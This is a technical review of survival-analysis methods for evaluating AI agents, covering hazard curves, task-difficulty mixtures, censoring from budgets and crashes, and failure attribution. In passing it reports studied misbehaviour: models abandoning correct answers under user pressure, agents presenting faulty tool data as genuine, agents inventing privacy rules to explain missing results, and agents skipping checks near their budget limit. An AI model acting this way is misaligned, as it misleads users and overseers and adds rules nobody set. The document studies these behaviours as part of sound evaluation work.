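Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, measured time in conversational turns. They asked nine models 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and followed each correct answer with up to eight messages pressing the model to change it, for instance by claiming expertise or appealing to emotion. The event is the first wrong answer, and a conversation is censored if the model is still correct after the eighth message. The data cover 36,951 turns. All wrong answers count as the same event, whether the model gave in to the user or misread the message, so the results cannot show which kind of failure is most common at each turn.

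Each model was tested on a different set of questions, because any question it first got wrong was dropped. A weak model's set contained only questions easy enough for it to answer correctly at first, which probably makes it look better than it is in comparisons with a stronger model.

Li and colleagues measured drift, the difference in meaning between each message and the one before. A sudden jump sharply raised the hazard of a wrong answer, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. But greater total drift since the start seemed to lengthen the expected time to failure, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. They interpret this as a sign that models adapt to a shifting conversation, and argue that the effect is not an artefact because it appears in two kinds of survival model.

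However, both kinds of model were fitted to the same surviving conversations. A conversation has to last to accumulate drift, and those that last are disproportionately about questions the language model answers well. The paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as a high-risk group, with a median of 4.2 rounds before failure, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

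### The half-life of an agent

Differences between tasks have caused most trouble on the clock of human time. The research organisation METR runs agents on tasks of very different lengths and records how long each task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which it succeeds on half the tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute a human would need. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

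S(t) = (1/2)^(t/t₅₀),

where t₅₀ is the time horizon, which now works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

The formula predicts an 80% horizon 0.322 times as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and Ord puts the difference within the margin of error. Ord suggested that success falls exponentially with task length because a task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. This would also mean that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

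People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half the tasks of 1.5 hours and still on more than 20% of those of 12 hours, where a constant hazard would leave 0.4%. (Ord prints 6.25%, which halves the rate with each doubling of length instead of every 1.5 hours.)

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp[−(t/τ)^κ].

Here τ sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is smaller and rises if it is larger. The estimated κ was significantly below 1 for every model, with recent ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and was near 0.37 for humans. The results for the models persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the assumption of a constant hazard. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

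The curve's shape matters most far from the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on a four-hour task 6% of the time if κ = 1 and 20% of the time if κ = 0.6. It succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of at most 52 seconds if κ = 1, or 3 seconds if κ = 0.6. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible a priori, but concedes that the data are not enough to choose between them.

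### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

The hazard curve can fall even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose 100 runs start on hard tasks, with a tool-error hazard of 0.2 at every step, and 100 start on easy tasks, with a tool-error hazard of zero. Only tool errors end a run.

| Step | Hard tasks at risk | Easy tasks at risk | Expected tool errors | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
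| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | 16 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 64 | 100 | 12.8 | 0.078 |

The pooled hazard falls by more than a fifth in two steps, even though no individual task's hazard changes. This happens because hard tasks leave the risk set faster, so easy tasks make up a growing share of it.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, noting that some tasks may be easier per minute than others and that averaging them would look like a declining hazard. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned the warning into a proof. METR's log-logistic curve is

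S(t) = 1/[1 + (t/t₅₀)^γ],

where γ controls how steeply success falls. Zhao showed that whenever γ is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce this curve exactly. The case γ = 1 takes one line. Let each task have its own constant hazard λ per minute, and let λ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/t₅₀ across tasks. The average of exp(−λt) is then 1/(1 + t/t₅₀), which is the curve itself.

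Zhao's general result uses frailty, the hidden multiplier on the hazard. A task with frailty Z has success probability exp[−Z(t/τ)^κ], where κ now describes the hazard within a single task. If frailty is unrelated to task length, a log-logistic curve with slope γ is compatible with every κ ≥ γ. At γ = 0.8, tasks whose hazards fall (κ = 0.8), stay constant (κ = 1) or rise (κ = 2) can all produce the same horizon curve, each with a different distribution of frailty, so testing more tasks would not distinguish these cases, however many were added.

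The same holds for the Weibull fits. A fitted shape of 0.6 is only a lower limit on κ within tasks. Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and suitably varied difficulty, and a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.532. An analyst who ignored the differences in difficulty would have taken this for a steep decline in the hazard.

You can quickly check γ from a published horizon curve, because γ is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio is 15/59, almost exactly a quarter, so γ is about 1. Under Zhao's model, this is consistent with a constant or rising hazard but does not support a falling one.

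We can learn so little from a horizon data set because of what it records. An agent that passes a 60-minute task got through all 60 minutes of human work, and one that fails went wrong at some unknown minute before the end. Each task also has only one length, so comparing a short task with a long one always means comparing two different tasks.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once helps, because runs of the same task share its difficulty. If the runs are independent given the task, two of them both succeed with probability exp[−2Z(t/τ)^κ]. Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/κ) times as long. The probability that two runs both succeed on a task of length t is therefore S(2^(1/κ) × t), which can be read off the single-run curve once κ is known. Turned around, the distance between the two curves gives κ. For γ = 0.8 and a task at the 50%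 horizon, the formula gives these values:

| Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (κ = 0.8) | 50% | 33.3% |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 50% | 36.5% |
| Rising (κ = 2) | 50% | 43.1% |

If hazards rise within tasks but the overall curve is as shallow as before, tasks must differ more from one another, and runs of the same task must have the same outcome more often.

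Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data, focusing on models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the main analyses, the 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release and for three of the five with suitable data in the newer one. No model's interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. These counts use only pairs of runs launched at different times, since runs launched together may agree because of shared infrastructure, and such agreement would look like a rising hazard.

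The result depends on how METR timed the tasks. On tasks in the newer release with measured rather than estimated human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard. The analysis is good evidence that the decline in hazard Ord accepted has not been shown, but weaker evidence that hazards rise.

### Does a long task begin like a short one?

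All these readings of κ as a within-task shape depend on what Zhao calls a prefix assumption, that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. For the booking agent, the first ten minutes of planning a two-week tour would have to be as hard as a ten-minute booking. The assumption could fail simply because the tour comes with a longer email thread to read.

Outcomes recorded only at the end of a task usually cannot show whether longer tasks are harder from the start. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 10-minute tasks and 50% of 60-minute tasks. If we assume that the first ten minutes of a 60-minute task are as hard as a 10-minute task, we can draw a single survival curve through both points. The curve fits perfectly even if the 60-minute tasks were already harder in their first ten minutes, because the extra difficulty only makes it steeper. The data can contradict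 the assumption in special cases, such as when the agent completes a larger share of the longer tasks.

Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments on a task with a checkable answer at every step. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, then repeatedly multiplies the number by an entry from one list and adds the matching entry from the other. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task. Each experiment used 100 new instances, each run eight times at each length, so Zhao could compare the same steps of the same instance across lengths.

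In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. The drops were 14.0 and 12.8 points in the second experiment, which used two sampling settings, and 9.5 points in the third. The fourth experiment used gpt-oss-20b instead, with tasks of 48 and 96 steps, and accuracy on the shared steps fell by 31.5 points. Some of the 96-step runs produced no readable answer, but the drop would still be at least 22.8 points if all of those were counted as correct.

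The third experiment divided the drop into parts by giving the model the long lists but asking for only 24 values. The longer lists accounted for 11.5 points of the drop, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more values accounted for 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and an extra sentence in the instructions accounted for −3.3. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists were again the largest part, at 16.9 points, but asking for more values also had a clear effect, at 11.4 points.

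Step records from the same runs show how the hazard changed within a task, without the prefix assumption. In the first experiment, the share of 48-step runs that were correct throughout was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if every instance had been equally risky in both halves. The hazard on this task therefore rose within runs for at least some instances. It also depended on task length. In the second experiment, under the recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

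These results come from two open models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. Its direction still matters for METR's data, because harder openings in longer tasks raise the estimate of κ. The rising hazards in Zhao's reanalysis could therefore mean that agents get worse as they work, or only that tasks which take people longer also give the agent more material from the start. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by checking whether each run is still correct at a fixed point and by giving some instances at two lengths.

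### Mixtures when several causes operate

With a single event, a mixture of constant hazards can only make the pooled hazard fall. With competing endings it can also make a cause-specific hazard rise or hide the mixture altogether. The pooled hazard of cause k is an average over groups of tasks,

hₖ(t) = w₁(t)hₖ₁(t) + w₂(t)hₖ₂(t) + …,

where w₁(t) is the share of the risk set that belongs to group 1 at step t. Every ending changes these shares, including success.

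Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on routine trips, which succeed with a hazard of 40% per step and never misgeneralize, and 100 on unusual trips, which misgeneralize with a hazard of 10% per step and never succeed. The pooled hazard of misgeneralization is 5% at step 1. At step 2, 60 routine and 90 unusual trips remain in the risk set, so the hazard is 9/150, or 6%, and at step 3 it is 6.9%. The pooled hazard rises only because the routine trips finish sooner, but an engineer might conclude that the agent becomes more likely to misgeneralize as a run goes on.

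We can use the counts to partly check whether a shift in the mix of tasks explains a rising hazard. If each task's hazard is constant, the expected number of endings by a given cause cannot grow from one step to the next, because the runs at risk at each step are a subset of those at risk at the step before. In this example, the expected number of misgeneralizations falls from 10 to 9 to 8.1 while the hazard rises. In the 200 runs from the section on estimation, misgeneralizations rose from 10 at step 1 to 15 at step 2. A shift in the mix cannot explain that increase, though chance easily could.

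Those 200 runs also show how a mixture can hide. Their hazard of tool error was 10% at every step, which looks like the signature of uniform tasks. But these groups would produce exactly the same totals:

| Step | Hard tasks at risk | Tool errors on hard tasks | Other endings on hard tasks | Easy tasks at risk | Other endings on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 100 | 25 |
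| 2 | 75 | 15 | 15 | 75 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 9 | 30 | 15 |

The outage after step 2 removes 15 runs from each group. Hard tasks have a tool-error hazard of 20% throughout and easy tasks have none. The pooled hazard stays at 10% because easy tasks finish at the same rate as hard tasks fail, so each group always makes up half of the risk set.

Pooling easy and hard tasks still gives the correct average incidence here. By step 3, tool errors end 20 + 15 + 9 = 44% of runs on hard tasks and none on easy ones, and the average is 22%, which matches the Aalen–Johansen estimate. But neither kind of task has a 22% risk, and an office where 80% of tasks are hard should expect tool errors to end about 35% of its runs by that step.

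### Stratification and shared frailty

If the analyst knows what makes tasks hard, the simplest response is to estimate the hazards separately for each group of tasks, then average the incidences across groups, weighted by the mix of tasks expected in deployment. Dhodapkar and Pishori took the first of these steps when they fitted a separate Markov chain to each category of task.

Regression can stratify as well. Each task i gets its own baseline hazard, while the effect of the safeguard is common to all:

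hₖᵢ(t | x) = hₖᵢ₀(t) × exp(βₖx).

Hidden differences between tasks distort hazard ratios. In the mixture where only tool errors end runs, suppose a safeguard halves the hazard on hard tasks from 0.2 to 0.1. The ratio of the pooled hazard with the safeguard to the pooled hazard without it is 0.50, 0.53 and 0.57 at the first three steps. The safeguard works equally well at every step, but it appears to wear off because it keeps more hard tasks in the risk set. A stratified regression compares runs only with other runs of the same task, and recovers 0.5 at every step. The evaluator has to run each task both with and without the safeguard to make this comparison. Tasks on which no run ever has a tool error add nothing to the estimate.

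Stratification removes the differences between tasks from the comparison without estimating how large they are. A shared frailty model estimates them. It gives all runs of task i the same hidden multiplier,

hₖᵢ(t) = Zᵢ × hₖ₀(t),

and assumes a distribution for Z across tasks, often a gamma distribution with mean 1 and a variance v to be estimated. In continuous time, if hₖ₀ is constant and no other ending operates, the pooled hazard is then hₖ₀/(1 + v × hₖ₀ × t). With a baseline of 0.1 per hour and a variance of 1, it halves to 0.05 after ten hours, though the hazard of each task stays where it was.

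Information about the variance v comes from agreement between runs of the same task. Five runs on each of 40 tasks give 400 same-task pairs. If every task had a 10% hazard of tool error at step 1, both runs would fail there in about four pairs. If half the tasks had a 20% hazard and half had none, both would fail in about eight. The flat pooled hazard does not show this difference, although with so few tasks, a count of eight could also occur by chance when all tasks have the same hazard. With only one run per task, the estimate of v would depend almost entirely on the assumed shapes of the baseline and the frailty distribution. Zhao found the same weakness in readings of the horizon curve.

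When runs can end in several ways, putting the same multiplier Z on every hazard would make hard tasks succeed faster as well as fail faster, which is implausible. Success and each failure mode should instead have their own multipliers, which can be correlated, so that a confusing itinerary can raise the hazards of tool error and misgeneralization while lowering the hazard of success. With three endings, this adds three variances and three correlations to estimate from the same runs. The correlations between failure modes are a form of dependence between causes, which cannot be estimated from single runs.

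## Censoring in agent evaluations

Hidden difficulty also affects which runs are censored. A confusing itinerary raises both the chance of a tool error and the chance that the agent will first use up its budget, hit a time limit or crash the test software. The standard estimates are valid only if the censored runs would have ended like comparable runs that continued.

Censoring is administrative when the study's design sets a limit that stops runs regardless of how they are going. For agents, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) requires that, on a given task, the time at which an outside limit would stop a run carry no information about when its outcome would have become clear. A fixed step budget meets this requirement, but a monitor that halts runs because they look likely to fail violates it and makes the censoring informative.

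Whether a stop counts as censoring depends on the question. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* defines a censoring event as one that leaves all later values of the outcome of interest unknown. Suppose a supervisor halts the booking agent in the middle of a task. If the company wants to know how often misuse occurs with the supervisor on duty, the outcome is known, because the run ended without misuse. The intervention is then a competing event, and Bouke gives it its own hazard. If the company wants to know how often misuse would occur without a supervisor, the run is censored, and the censoring is informative because the supervisor chose to halt that run.

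The same reasoning applies to the other ways a run can stop. In the table, the harness is the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools. A provider filter is a check by the company hosting the model, and it may cut off a request that looks harmful.

| How the run stops | Usual treatment | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step budget | Administrative censoring | Informative if evaluators extend the budget for promising runs |
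| Timeout | Administrative censoring if the analysis counts minutes | Informative if the analysis counts steps and slow runs fail more often |
| Harness crash | Harmless censoring if the cause lies outside the run, such as a power cut | Informative if hard runs crash more often; a terminal event if the agent's own output caused the crash |
| Provider filter | Competing event if the deployed agent will have the same filter | Informative censoring if it will not |
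| Human intervention | Competing event if the deployed agent will have the same supervision | Informative censoring if it will not |
| Exclusion from the analysis | Informative if the reason for it is related to the outcome | Harmless, though wasteful, if it is not |
| Success or safe stop | Competing event | None when the question is how often runs fail |

Timeouts are common, and they affect some agents far more than others. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had timed out. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's own harness than with the benchmark's plainer one. Extending the limit up to 32-fold closed the gap, so the plainer harness's lower score was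 mostly due to slowness. The benchmark grades whatever state the agent leaves behind, even after a timeout, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed.

Crashes are harder to classify, because the agent may have caused them. Raghu and colleagues ran an agent 500 times on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The agent completed 163 runs and used up its step budget in 145. In the other 192, the harness could not parse the agent's output. They excluded these runs as informative censoring, since malformed output is plausibly associated with failure. In a study of failure modes, it would be better to count them as a terminal event, because the agent produced the bad output and a travel company using the same software would have received no ticket. Excluding them also removes the most common ending in the data.

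The runs stopped by the budget ended after 30 steps, while the completed runs averaged 9.88. Raghu and colleagues take this as consistent with harder tasks exhausting the budget. But part of the difference is automatic, since only a long run can reach the budget. For the same reason, dropping the censored runs would over-represent early events, as *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* warns.

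Evaluators also have a financial reason to stop runs that seem to be going badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how much more budget they would need and to raise an alert when completion became unlikely. Stopping early saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. Evaluators who do this should record these stops as a separate type of ending, because they depend directly on the expected outcome.

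### Why success and safe stops are not censoring

Counting successes as censoring was part of the Kaplan–Meier error that raised the estimated risk of tool error in the 200 runs from 22% to 27.1%. *Informative Censoring*, a paper on hospital deaths from COVID-19, describes a similar problem with 100 hypothetical patients, 80 of whom go home alive before day 30. If discharge counts as censoring, each of the 20 who remain gets a weight of 5 so that together they represent all 100. But the 80 left because they had recovered, so the patients still in hospital are poor substitutes for them unless the weights take account of health. Estimating how many patients die in hospital doesn't require substitutes, because those 80 are already known to have left alive.

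An agent that stops safely when it detects trouble ends the runs closest to harm. If the analyst censors those runs, the analysis treats them as having the same risk as the safer runs that continued. The estimated risk of harm may then also be too low as an estimate of what would happen if the agent could not stop.

### What a fixed budget can show

When runs are cut off at a fixed step budget, the incidence of each outcome up to that budget can still be estimated. The evaluator of the 200 runs observed a risk set at each of the three steps, so the 22% incidence of tool error by step 3 requires no assumption about later steps. An estimated 22.5% of runs would still be going after step 3, and these could end in any way, so the incidence of tool error by step 6 could be anywhere from 22% to 44.5%. If every hazard stayed at its step-3 value, it would be 25.9%. If none of the remaining trips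 could succeed and the failure hazards stayed the same, it would be 27.5%. Three steps of data are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

The same budget can censor many of one model's attempts and none of another's. In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), agents using one interface had up to 100 steps to complete each computer task. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 148 tasks, GPT-5.4 on 29 per run and Claude Opus 5.5 on none. The success rates within 100 steps can still be compared, but only the records for Claude Opus 5.5 show how every attempt ended.

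Counting exhausted budgets as failures hides how many runs would have succeeded with more tokens. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent repaired small faulty programs, with 544 runs in each condition. Under a cap of 1,532 tokens, which the agent did not know about, it resolved 53.5% of runs. In the uncapped condition, which had only a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, it resolved 73.5%. An agent cannot react to a cap it doesn't know about, so 53.5% is a fair estimate of how often the uncapped agent would succeed within roughly 1,532 tokens. But all 253 unresolved runs in the capped condition had stopped at the cap. Judging by the uncapped condition, about 43% of them would have succeeded with more tokens.

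Evaluators should also compare agents at the same budget. *PAST-Bench* (2026) compares several agent programs built on one model and gives most of them 300 seconds per task, but gives one 1,200. A run that times out or crashes scores zero. If the agents do not know their time limits, an analyst with timed records can compare them all at 300 seconds by ignoring everything that happened after that.

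### When the agent knows its budget

Such a comparison can fail if the agents' budgets are visible to them. Suppose the booking agent skips its usual checks on its last step, which doubles its hazard of tool error there from 10% to 20%. With a budget of three steps, the incidence of tool error by step 2 is 17.5%, because the agent has not yet skipped any checks. With a budget of two steps, it is 10% + 20% × 75% = 25%. An analyst who estimated the two-step risk from the three-step runs would underestimate it by 7.5 percentage points.

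Each estimate is correct at its own budget. According to Bouke, under administrative censoring the incidences up to the budget can be estimated whether or not the agent knows the limit. But if the agent knows it, the hazards may depend on how many steps remain. Applying an estimate from one budget to another then requires a model of that dependence.

Agents can learn to adapt in this way. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes training that rewards agents for succeeding within a stated budget. The trained agents made more calls per step, increasingly so as the step budget tightened, so each step under a tight budget contains more opportunities for a tool error. Training may not be necessary. In case studies in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro chose different search strategies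 under high and low budgets when it was shown how much budget remained.

Nabi and colleagues found no such benefit in the most careful test of disclosure itself. Telling the agent about the enforced cap raised its success rate from 53.5% to 57.9%, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length raised it to 60.7%. That sentence described the task as one item in a batch of automated evaluations. Compared with this placebo, disclosure changed the rate by −2.8 percentage points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). At a tighter cap, the change was −4.2 points (interval −8.1 to −0.2). A running countdown did no better than a neutral message at each turn.

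These results come mainly from one open model on short repairs, with caps that allowed one or two attempts and left little room to plan. The caps counted tokens, which agents estimate badly. Nabi and colleagues note that agents can count their remaining turns exactly, so disclosing a turn limit might have more effect. The experiment measured the final success rate, which can stay the same while the hazards at individual steps change. Bouke proposes running each budget both hidden and disclosed, then testing whether hazards estimated at some budgets predict the incidence at others.

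### Bouke's audit of 102 evaluations

Bouke's audit found no evaluation with every field needed to estimate the competing hazards, and it also shows which fields are missing. Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings and developers' publications for multi-step agent evaluations that measured unauthorized action, stopping, cheating, persistence or budget exhaustion. The search ended when two consecutive rounds of queries found nothing new. Bouke then answered the same questions about every evaluation, and a script used the answers to determine which hazards could be estimated.

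| Question | Answers among the 102 evaluations |
|---|---|
| Are exhausted budgets separate from failures? | Yes in 10, partly in 10, no in 79 |
| Does the agent know its budget? | Yes in 5, partly in 2, no in 3, not stated in 90 |
| What counts as a step? | 17 different units, from a tool call to a minute |
| Are step records public? | In full for 20, in part for 6 |
| Is a safe stop a separate outcome? | Fully in 26, partly in 11 |

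Recording exhausted budgets and failures as the same outcome does the most damage, because the analyst can't tell which runs were still at risk when observation ended. Of the 26 evaluations that released at least some step records, only three clearly separated the two. A study of reasoning effort came closest to meeting every condition. It released 840 runs with a fixed unit and undisclosed budgets, and recorded prohibited calls whether they took effect or the environment blocked them, but had no category for a safe stop. Bouke proposes a standard record for each step to fill these gaps.

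The counts are less certain than they look. One person answered the questions first, and a second coder then answered the key ones for 30 evaluations without seeing the first answers. The two agreed only 73–77% of the time on whether an evaluation separated exhausted budgets, distinguished blocked attempts or released step records. A third pass checked 50 evaluations against the original sources and changed 108 of the first coder's 550 answers. The other 52 evaluations still depend on a single reading.

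Bouke also counted silence as "no", so some of the 79 may have separated exhaustion from failure without saying so. Even if a fifth of the 79 were miscoded, about 63 of the 102 evaluations would still merge the two. The finding that no evaluation met every condition is better supported, because the third pass covered all 26 that released step records. It could still be wrong if the first coder overlooked such records in one of the others. The questions come from Bouke's model, so an evaluation can fail the audit and still serve its own purpose well.

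General benchmarks of agents' abilities often merge the same outcomes. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) counts runs that exceed 250 steps as unresolved. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) groups timeouts, exhausted loop limits and unhandled tool errors as "system-level failure", although an analyst would treat a timeout as censoring and a tool error as a cause of failure. Separating them takes little effort. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests agents on repairing simulated power grids, uses software to label each run as a success, exhausted budget, timeout, model failure or tool failure.

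### A case of informative exclusion

Excluding runs can change a result even when the paper reports every exclusion. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested how agents respond when a tool fails silently. The tool reported success but returned an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code or a record with most of its fields missing. Four models each handled 30 routine requests for business data, such as an account balance, with each of the four faults, for a total of 480 runs. Another model judged whether the agent had admitted the problem, presented the faulty data as genuine, or invented a privacy rule to explain the missing answer.

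Singh excluded 84 runs, 66 in which the agent reached the software's limit on repeated steps and 18 in which it made an invalid tool call. This removed 31% of the runs with the unfamiliar error code (37 runs), compared with 13% of the rest. Singh attributes the higher rate to the Llama models, which kept retrying when they encountered the code.

Among the remaining 396 runs, 224 presented faulty data as genuine, a rate of 56.6%. If none of the excluded runs would have done so, the rate among all 480 is 46.7%. If all of them would have, it is 64.2%. The range differs greatly between models:

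| Model | Runs kept, of 120 | Reported rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 120 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 117 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 74.6% | 39.2% | 86.7% |
| All four | 396 | 56.6% | 46.7% | 64.2% |

Singh suggests that smaller models are more prone to this failure, because Llama 3.1 8B has the highest observed rate. But nearly half of its runs are missing, so its true rate could be the lowest of the four. Singh also writes that the GPT models had no exclusions, although the counts show that GPT-4o-mini lost three runs.

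The range from 47% to 64% estimates how often agents would present faulty data as genuine if every run continued until it produced an answer. The range is narrower for an operator who keeps the limit on repeated steps, because the 66 runs that reached the limit never gave an answer and so did not mislead anyone. Only the 18 invalid calls remain in doubt, which puts the rate between 46.7% and 50.4%. The reported 56.6% is correct for runs that gave an answer, but too high for runs in general.

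In Singh's main result, agents invented privacy rules in 1 of 396 runs under the original instructions and in 15 of 380 when told to protect private data. If anywhere from none to all of the missing runs contained an invented rule, the rate could be 0.2–17.7% before the change and 3.1–24.0% after. These ranges overlap, so the bounds alone do not establish a rise. The evidence is better for the GPT models, which invented a rule in none of 237 runs under the original instructions, with three runs missing, and in 10 of 240 under the new ones. Their rate would have risen even if all three missing runs had contained an invented rule.

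### Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights

Bounds make no use of what the log shows about a run before it stopped. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights do. If runs of a certain kind have a one-in-four chance of escaping censoring, each one that escapes counts as four. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* sets out the method for clinical trials, and it carries over to agents in three steps:

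1. Estimate pᵢ(j), the probability that run i is censored just before step j, given that it has lasted that long and given everything recorded about it so far. Logistic regression is the usual tool.
2. Give each run still under observation at step t the weight Wᵢ(t) = 1/{[1 − pᵢ(1)] × [1 − pᵢ(2)] × … × [1 − pᵢ(t)]}.
3. Recalculate each cause-specific hazard as the total weight of the runs that end by that cause at step t, divided by the total weight of the runs at risk.

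Suppose that a harness crash, rather than an unrelated outage, cut off the 30 booking runs after step 2. The harness tended to crash when the booking service had already sent an unclear reply, which the log records:

| Unclear reply by step 2? | Still going | Cut off | Observed at step 3 | Weight | Tool errors at step 3 | Weighted tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 30 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
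| No | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The totals match the original data, with 60 runs observed at step 3 and six tool errors among them. The ordinary estimator, which weights all 60 runs equally, gave an incidence of 22%. The new weights count the six errors as 18, which raises the incidence to (35 + 18)/200, or 26.5%, because the crash had mostly removed runs that would have ended in a tool error.

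*Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* lists five assumptions behind the weights: no unmeasured confounding, positivity, consistency, a correctly specified model and no measurement error. For agents, the first two are probably the hardest to satisfy. No unmeasured confounding means the log must record everything that makes a run more likely both to be cut off and to fail. If the harness crashes on confusing itineraries and the log doesn't include how confusing they were, the weights will not correct the bias.

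Positivity means that every kind of run must have some chance of continuing. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) violates this assumption because its software ends a run as soon as success within the limit on tool calls becomes impossible. This does not affect the success rate within the limit, since those runs could not have succeeded. But a researcher who wanted to know what agents do after wasting too many calls could not use weighting to find out, because none of those runs continue.

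### When bounds are the better report

Weighting can also produce very imprecise estimates. In the booking example, one more or one fewer tool error among the ten heavily weighted runs would change the estimated incidence by two percentage points. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) shows that this instability grows as censoring becomes heavier. Weighting also requires covariates for the censored runs, and *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that these are often unavailable. Evaluators cannot use weighting, for example, if they delete the logs of crashed runs.

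Bounds require only the number of missing runs. For the booking runs, the incidence of tool error by step 3 is at least 41/200, or 20.5%, and at most 71/200, or 35.5%, whatever caused the crash. If few runs are missing, the bounds are narrow and weighting is hardly worth the effort. If many are missing for reasons that nobody recorded, wide bounds describe the uncertainty better than a single weighted figure. Weights are most useful when a moderate number of runs are missing and the log shows why they stopped.

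Bounds on an agent's pass rate can be needlessly wide when the missing runs stopped for reasons unrelated to the task. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of runs from their breakdown of Terminal-Bench outcomes because of infrastructure errors, such as failed logins and interruptions at the model's provider. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining runs, its pass rate over all runs could be anywhere from 44% to 71%. Failed logins have little to do with whether the agent could have done the task, so the true value is probably much closer to 60% than to either limit. Evaluators can avoid the problem by repeating the affected runs, provided they apply the same rule to every agent.

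A tipping-point analysis, which works out how badly the missing runs would have to have gone to change a decision, is often easier to use than the bounds. *Optimizing Use of Real‐World Data in Regulatory Decision Making for Medical Devices* describes it as a common approach in clinical studies of devices, and notes that data cannot show whether censoring is informative. Suppose the travel company will accept tool errors in at most 25% of runs, or 50 of the 200. It has observed 41 tool errors, so the decision changes only if at least 10 of the 30 missing runs would have ended in a tool error at step 3. That is a rate of 33%, compared with 10% among the runs observed at that step. An engineer can then read the logs of the 30 runs and judge whether a rate that high is plausible.

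## Masked and wrong cause labels

The cause of a failure may be uncertain even when every run has an observed ending. A cause is masked if the record leaves it blank or only narrows it to a set of candidates, and misclassified if the record gives the wrong one. If the record is right about which runs failed and when, masked and misclassified causes don't affect the risk sets, the total hazard or the survival function, but they can cause errors in how the total hazard is divided among the causes.

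### How accurate the labels are

Most of the evidence comes from research on failure attribution, the task of finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent at fault and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Labelling took them 84 hours in total, and each was at first uncertain about 15–30% of the labels. When language models read the same logs, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

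Methods have since improved. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to find the decisive step from a language model's internal activations. The network found the step in 45.4% of the Who&When runs by automatically assembled teams and 33.3% of those by Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team of five agents. GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the logs one step at a time without special training, scored 32.0% and 19.0%. Always naming the first step scores 16.1% and 1.7%.

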